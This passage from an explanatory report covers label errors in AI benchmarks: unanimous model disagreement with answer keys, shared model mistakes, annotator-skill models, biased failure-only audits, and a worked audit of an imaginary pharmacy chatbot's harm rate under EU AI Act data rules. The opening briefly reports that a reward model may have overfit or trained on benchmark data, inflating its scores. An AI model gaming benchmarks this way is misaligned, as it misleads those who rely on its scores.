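Flagged items can also cast doubt on a model's scores. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspicious labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, but either would give a buyer reason to distrust its high scores.

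### Twelve models against the answer key

An even simpler method is to look for questions on which every model's answer differs from the answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

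On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The expert review by Gema and colleagues had already covered 34 of them. Yue and Vance found 29 more errors among the other 35 and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an answer that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

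One question was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key was that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

At least 91% of the unanimous flags were therefore correct, even if the key turns out to be right in all six unresolved cases. But the earlier expert review had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys to those questions. Unanimity therefore missed the other 51, or 60%.

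Recall is low because a single model can break unanimity. If each of twelve models independently matched a wrong key 7% of the time, at least one would match it on 58% of the wrongly keyed questions. A model might match by guessing, by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or by having memorized the key in training. Requiring only eight or nine models to agree would catch more errors but also flag more questions on which the key is right.

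### When models share a mistake

Models that agree unanimously can also be wrong together. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues looked for suspicious answer keys in MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. Using three models, they found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same option and the key was a different one. But when two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

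Degtiarev and colleagues therefore used unanimity only to decide which questions people should check first. Unanimity is even weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, where any two models that reject the key must give the same answer. They also report that an earlier version of their program sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key, and that fixing this bug multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

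Shared mistakes can be even more common on specialist subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Changing the answer key to match the majority would have introduced errors wherever the majority was wrong.

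Repeated answers from one model can agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, the eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. These rates don't apply to the MMLU method, because eight answers from one model are much less independent than answers from twelve models. Some of the 100 apparent mistakes may also be errors in MedQA's key, which the researchers treated as correct.

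Wang and colleagues then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to have been wrong, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

When models unanimously disagree with an answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the test is easy for them. Suppose that the key is wrong on 2% of an exam's questions and that the models all give the right answer on 60% of those, or 1.2% of the exam. If they all make the same mistake on another 0.1% of the exam, about 92% of their unanimous disagreements with the key are due to errors in the key. If they all make the same mistake on 5% instead, as they might on a harder exam, that share falls to 19%. MMLU is easy for the best current models, which probably explains why unanimity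 worked so well there. On a test at the limit of the models' abilities, it would be risky to change the key just because they all disagree with it.

The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal falls between these cases. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. The automated auditor found fault with only 65 of the 107, so it accepted the answer key on at least 29 questions where most of the models agreed on a different answer. Specialists would have to decide whether the models or the auditor made the mistake.

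### Repeated human labels and annotator skill

The older way to find wrong labels is to ask several people to label each item and look at where they differ. A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, although some are more careful than others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's skill from the labels alone:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional truth.
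2. For each annotator, calculate how often they give each label to items of each provisional class.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose Ana labels 90% of harmful replies and 5% of safe ones "harmful". Ben and Carla each label 60% of harmful replies and 20% of safe ones "harmful". Ana calls a reply harmful, and the other two call it safe. If the reply is harmful, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%. If it is safe, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%. If half of all replies are harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is 82%, so "harmful" is the more likely label despite the majority vote. If only a tenth are harmful, the probability falls to 33%.

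The method assumes that, for items of the same true class, annotators make their mistakes independently. This assumption fails if Ben and Carla don't know a custom that Ana does, such as what chrysanthemums mean in France. They will agree on every reply about flowers, and the method may rate Ana as the unreliable one. The method also needs several labels per item, and developers often pay for only one, as Redwood Research did for most of its training snippets.

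Models of annotator skill are closely related to item response theory, which in effect treats 114 AI models as annotators of unknown ability. GLAD, a 2009 method, estimates the difficulty of each item and the skill of each annotator. When Land and Bikel applied it to the same answers, its precision in the top 200 was 81.5%, compared with 95% for their own method.

| Method | What it needs | Errors it is likely to miss |
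|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Labels and held-out predictions from one kind of model | Consistent errors in one kind of item |
| Item response theory | Answers from dozens of models of varied ability | Wrong labels that all the models match |
| Unanimous disagreement | Answers from several strong models | Wrong labels that even one model matches |
| Dawid and Skene | Several human labels per item | Mistakes that most annotators share |

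A developer can use models to flag labels for people to review. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues), a panel of models picked out suspicious labels in a test of word meanings, and three professional dictionary editors independently reviewed each one. The editors changed a label only if at least two of them agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer.

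This is slower than accepting the models' corrections, but it shows how reliable the new labels are. Agreement among the three editors on the hard items was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. It rose when Philippov and colleagues merged meanings that differed only slightly, so some of the disagreement came from categories too fine for experts to apply consistently. The editors saw only the labels that the models had flagged, so they could not correct errors that the models had missed.

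### The bias of checking only failures

Developers often start an audit with the items where a model's answer differs from the label, because those are few and look suspicious. Starting there can make a test less accurate.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but errors in the answer key cause 30 of its correct answers to be marked wrong and 20 of its incorrect answers to be marked right. The model's score is 89.0%, which is 1 point too low. An auditor checks all 110 answers marked wrong and finds the 30 that are correct. Fixing them raises the score to 92.0%, which is 2 points too high. Every correction was right, but the score is now further from the true 90% because nobody looked for the 20 incorrect answers marked right.

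An audit that checks only the questions a model got wrong can raise the model's score but never lower it, whether the auditor corrects the faulty questions or removes them. If a developer checks only its own model's failures, the model also gains an unfair advantage over rivals that would have benefited from the same scrutiny. Checking every question that any of several models missed, as Vendrow and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

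In a test of harmful replies, rechecking only those that the grader marked as harmful biases the result in favour of the developer's safety claim. It removes false alarms but doesn't catch any harmful replies that the grader missed, so the recorded rate of harm can fall but not rise. The bias is less dangerous in an "inability" argument, because a higher score weakens that argument.

The auditor can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the passes. In the example, if the auditor checks 200 of the 890 passes and finds that 4 are undeserved, the estimate for all 890 is about 18. Adding these to the 80 genuine failures gives a failure rate of 9.8%, close to the true 10%. The sample has to be random because checking only passes that a detection program flags as suspicious would overstate how common undeserved passes are. A program that makes the same mistakes as the model would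 also miss some of them.

Some auditors already include a comparison sample. In a 2020 audit of the language dataset TACRED, cited by Philippov and colleagues, Alt and colleagues used disagreement among models to choose difficult examples for trained annotators, and added a control sample. It also helps to mix the passes with the failures and hide which is which, because reviewers who know they are looking at failures may be too quick to decide that the answer key is wrong.

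## Checking label quality before relying on a system

Programs that flag suspicious labels help a developer correct them, but they can't show how many errors remain. To estimate that number, careful people have to relabel a random sample. The procedure below uses the example of an imaginary pharmacy chain that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines.

### Stating the claim

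The chain tests the chatbot on 20,000 questions that customers sent to its pharmacists. Another AI model grades the replies and marks 200 as harmful, a recorded failure rate of 1%. The chain wants to claim that no more than 2% of replies are harmful.

Nobody can check that claim until the chain says which questions it covers and what "harmful" means. The chain chooses questions like those customers sent in the past year. It calls a reply harmful if a pharmacist using current guidance would have to correct it to protect the customer's health. It records the scope and definition before the audit, because a developer who has seen the results may be tempted to choose a definition that excludes unfavorable cases.

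### How much label error the claim can bear

Let q be the recorded failure rate, a the false alarms and m the missed failures, all as shares of the whole test. The true failure rate f is then

f = q − a + m

Here q is 1% and the limit is 2%, so the claim is true as long as m exceeds a by no more than 1 percentage point. Before the audit, a is set to zero in the chain because there may be no false alarms to offset the misses. For the claim to be true, then, at most 200 of the 19,800 replies the grader passed, or about 1%, can be harmful.

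A stricter claim needs much better labels. If the limit were 0.1% and the recorded rate 0.05%, the claim would hold only if the grader had missed no more than 10 harmful replies in the whole test.

### How many labels to check

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen labels are all correct is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who finds no errors in n labels can therefore say with 95% confidence that the noise rate is below 3/n. The auditor needs about 300 error-free checks to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

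The auditor needs a larger sample if some of the labels turn out to be wrong:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Checks needed to show a rate below 1% | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

Planning for the smallest sample is risky. If the grader wrongly passed 0.3% of the replies, well below the 1% the claim allows, 300 checks would still find at least one error 59% of the time.

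An auditor who wants a range instead of an upper bound can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. For three errors in 300 labels, the estimated error rate is 1% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A true error rate at the lower end would give a 2.5% chance of finding three or more errors, and one at the upper end would give the same chance of finding three or fewer.

The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For three errors in 300 it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, and for no errors it shrinks to the single value 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results and found that with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their simulated models had accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and rare errors are a harder case. If 1% of labels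 are wrong and an auditor checks 100, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of such samples have no errors.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives 0.3% to 2.9% for three errors in 300. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too cautious, but in a safety claim too much caution is better than too little.

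All these formulas assume that errors are independent. If 300 labels come from 30 conversations, and an annotator who misunderstands a conversation gets all ten of its labels wrong, the auditor has in effect checked only 30 items. The upper bound on the error rate for an error-free sample is then about 10%, not 1%.

The cost of an audit depends mostly on how long an expert needs for each item. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent 67 seconds per label, so 3,000 checks would take about 56 hours. Legal documents cost far more to label and review. For CUAD, a dataset of 510 contracts, law students labelled the contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed them. Bowyer and colleagues report an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract.

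### Extra checks on rare and dangerous cases

Of the 20,000 questions, 606 are about medicines for children, where a wrong dose can do more damage. The grader marked 6 of the replies to these as harmful. That is 1%, the same as for other customers, so the grader's figures give no reason for special concern.

A random sample of 1,500 passed replies would include only about 45 about children. Even if all 45 were safe, up to 7% (3/45) of the passed replies about children could still be harmful. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, likewise applies the 3/n rule separately to age and gender groups when a trial has recorded no cases of a side effect.

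The chain therefore samples each group of replies separately. Its pharmacists will check all 200 replies that the grader marked harmful, 300 of the 600 passed replies about children, and 1,200 of the 19,200 other passed replies. The last sample is large enough that the chain could find six errors and still have an upper bound just under 1%.

### Relabelling and settling disputes

Two pharmacists independently judge all 1,700 replies, in random order and without seeing the grader's verdicts. At two minutes per reply, this takes about 113 hours between them. They have to see the chatbot's replies in order to judge them, but auditors who relabel exam questions or X-rays should see neither the old label nor the tested model's answer, since people tend to accept suggestions.

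The pharmacists disagree on 40 replies. A third pharmacist reads their reasons, again without seeing the grader's verdict, and rules that 20 of the replies are harmful. The chain keeps a record of all 40 so it can check whether its conclusion depends on those rulings. If the disputes had shown that the definition of "harmful" was unclear, the chain would have had to rewrite the definition and relabel every reply the change might affect, including those the pharmacists had agreed on.

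#### What agreement can show

The two pharmacists agreed that 145 replies were harmful and 1,515 were safe, which together make up 97.6% of the replies. Each called about 9.7% of the replies harmful, so they would have agreed on 82.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (97.6 − 82.5) / (100 − 82.5), or about 0.87.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

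alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is also 0.87 here. It is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of reviewers and doesn't require all of them to label every item. It can also treat a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" as worse than one between "mild" and "moderate".

Both statistics depend on how common harmful replies are in the sample. Among the 1,200 other passed replies, the pharmacists agreed on 1,197, or 99.75%, but kappa is 0.57. Nearly all the replies they agreed on were obviously safe. Of the five replies that either pharmacist called harmful, they agreed on two.

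High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If the recommended dose of a drug changed last month and neither pharmacist has heard, they will both approve the old dose. The chain can test for shared errors like this by hiding replies with known dangerous mistakes among the others. If the pharmacists catch 90 of 100 planted mistakes, the real number of harmful replies is probably about 11% higher than they found, provided the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

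### Correcting the estimate

After the disputes are settled, the chain scales each sample up to the size of the group it came from. Each checked reply about children counts as two replies, and each checked reply from the other passed replies counts as 16.

| Group of replies | Total | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated harmful | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked harmful by the grader | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
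| Passed, about children | 600 | 300 | 12 | 24 | 41 |
| Passed, other | 19,200 | 1,200 | 3 | 48 | 140 |
| All replies | 20,000 | 1,700 | 165 | 222 (1.11%) | 331 (1.66%) |

The upper limits for the two sampled groups come from their 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chain can be at least 95% confident in the total.

The pharmacists found 15 harmful replies among the 1,500 passed ones they checked, or 1%. But the chain had deliberately checked more of the dangerous cases, so replies about children were overrepresented. Adjusting for this gives an estimate of 72 harmful replies among all 19,800 passed ones, or 0.36%.

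The grader's noise rate was low, about 0.6% (50 false alarms and an estimated 72 misses), but the grader missed about a third of the 222 harmful replies. The chain could use these error rates in a Rogan-Gladen correction for a later test of the same chatbot, but not for a test of a different chatbot.

#### When the overall rate hides a dangerous group

The corrected rate of 1.11% supports the claim, but the result for children doesn't. The grader had correctly flagged five harmful replies about children, and the pharmacists found 12 more. At least 17 of the 606 replies (2.8%) were therefore harmful, and the best estimate is 4.8%. Questions about children make up only 3% of the test, so their higher rate hardly affects the overall figure.

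The chain decides to send questions about children to a pharmacist and limit its claim to the rest. It also recalculates the figures as if all 40 disputed replies were harmful:

| | Using the third pharmacist's rulings | Counting every dispute as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, estimate | 1.11% | 1.39% |
| All questions, upper limit | 1.66% | 2.01% |
| Without children's questions, estimate | 1.00% | 1.22% |
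| Without children's questions, upper limit | 1.47% | 1.77% |

If every disputed reply counted as harmful, the original claim would narrowly fail, but the narrower one would still hold. These limits describe the 20,000 replies in the test. Chance differences between those and future questions add up to about 0.2 percentage points, which leaves the worst figure just below 2%. The narrower claim also depends on the chatbot recognising questions about children, which the chain has to test separately.

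The chain should publish the recorded rate, the corrected rate and its upper limit, the number of disputes, and the result for children. Few test developers report this much. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, notes that people increasingly rely on benchmarks for safety assurances. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

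That 16% figure also has some label noise, because one expert did most of the classifying for each paper. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa.

### Prediction-powered inference

The pharmacy audit combined a few expensive labels with many cheap ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for doing this. It starts from the average of the cheap labels and subtracts their average error, which it measures on a random sample with trusted labels:

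estimate = average cheap label − average of (cheap label − trusted label)

Suppose the chain also wants to know how often the chatbot leaves out a required warning. The grader flags a missing warning in 6% of 20,000 replies. Pharmacists check another 1,000 and find a missing warning in 50. On those 1,000, the grader wrongly flagged 20 replies and missed 10 real cases, so it overstated the rate by 1 percentage point. Subtracting that from 6% gives an estimate of 5%.

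The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V/n + W/N)

V is the variance of the grader's errors, W is the variance of its labels, n is the number of trusted labels and N is the number of labels from the grader. Here the margin is 1.1 percentage points. The pharmacists' labels alone also give an estimate of 5%, but with a margin of 1.35 points. The pharmacists would have to check about 1,450 replies to reach a 1.1-point margin on their own.

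The method can give a less precise estimate when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of good outputs as failures and the system really fails on only 0.1%, the false alarms make the interval about three times as wide as one based on the trusted labels alone.

*PPI++ (2023)* addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the cheap labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* writes the weighted version as

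estimate = λ × average cheap label + average of (trusted label − λ × cheap label)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. If the grader in the last example also misses 10% of failures, the best λ is about 0.08, and using the grader reduces the required number of trusted labels by only about 7%. Prediction-powered inference therefore helps least when failure rates are very low, which is the case that matters most for safety.

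The method also assumes that the trusted labels are correct, so it can't remove a mistake that all the pharmacists make. The interval above is unreliable when the sample contains only a few errors, although Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions that don't depend on large samples.

### What to clean, and when to use other evidence

A developer should usually clean the test set first. It is smaller than the training set, the safety claim depends on it directly, and without clean test labels the developer can't tell whether cleaning the training data has helped.

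Cleaning the training set makes sense once a reliable test has shown where the model fails. If the chatbot gives children adult doses, the chain should look for training examples with the same mistake before paying to fix scattered errors, which models tolerate better. If the same annotators labeled the training and test sets, the chain should clean both. Retraining changes the chatbot's replies, so the chain would need to repeat at least part of the audit.

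Sometimes a direct check is better than a label. For example, a program can compare each dose in a reply with an official dosing table, which is quicker and more consistent than asking a person whether the dose looks safe. The program may misread a reply and the table may be out of date, but both faults are easier to test for than errors in a reviewer's judgement.

A label audit is hardly practical for very rare failures. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 labels are wrong would take about 300,000 checks that find no errors, or 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A developer who needs that level of safety has to rely on other evidence, such as limits on what the system can do, and on monitoring after a restricted release.

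The chain could monitor the chatbot by having pharmacists check 50 randomly chosen live replies every week. If they found no harmful replies in a year, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies would be about 0.12%. Counting complaints can't replace these checks, because customers may not notice or report bad advice. Drug regulators face the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

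### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets data rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" (amended text, European Commission, *Article 10*). Recital 67, in the Act's explanatory introduction, also applies this to "the labels" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*).

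Article 10 also requires developers to manage annotation and labelling properly, look for harmful biases and state what the data are supposed to measure. That last duty is relevant to mistakes like using healthcare costs to measure medical need. For high-risk systems built without training a model on data, the article covers only the test data.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

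- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery

The delay gives European standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a developer who follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, lists the standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, as still under development in July 2026.

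According to StandICT.eu's page *Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, the standard will define ways to measure a dataset's correctness and other qualities. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a June 2025 draft, which had a separate section on annotations. Davenport leads the working group responsible for the standard.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259. Part 2 covers qualities such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, but its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) lets each organisation choose its own measures and acceptance criteria, which don't have to be numerical. The European version (ISO/IEC, 2025) adopts the published text unchanged.

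Part 3 covers data quality management, but ISO/IEC (2024) state that it does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. Part 4 has clauses on checking and revising labels. However, ISO/IEC (2024) define data quality there as meeting the organisation's own requirements, so a developer could satisfy the definition by setting lax ones.

Article 10 doesn't set a maximum noise rate or a minimum audit size. It also doesn't specify who is competent to judge a label, how to treat honest disagreement, or how much a developer must spend before the data count as free of errors "to the best extent possible".
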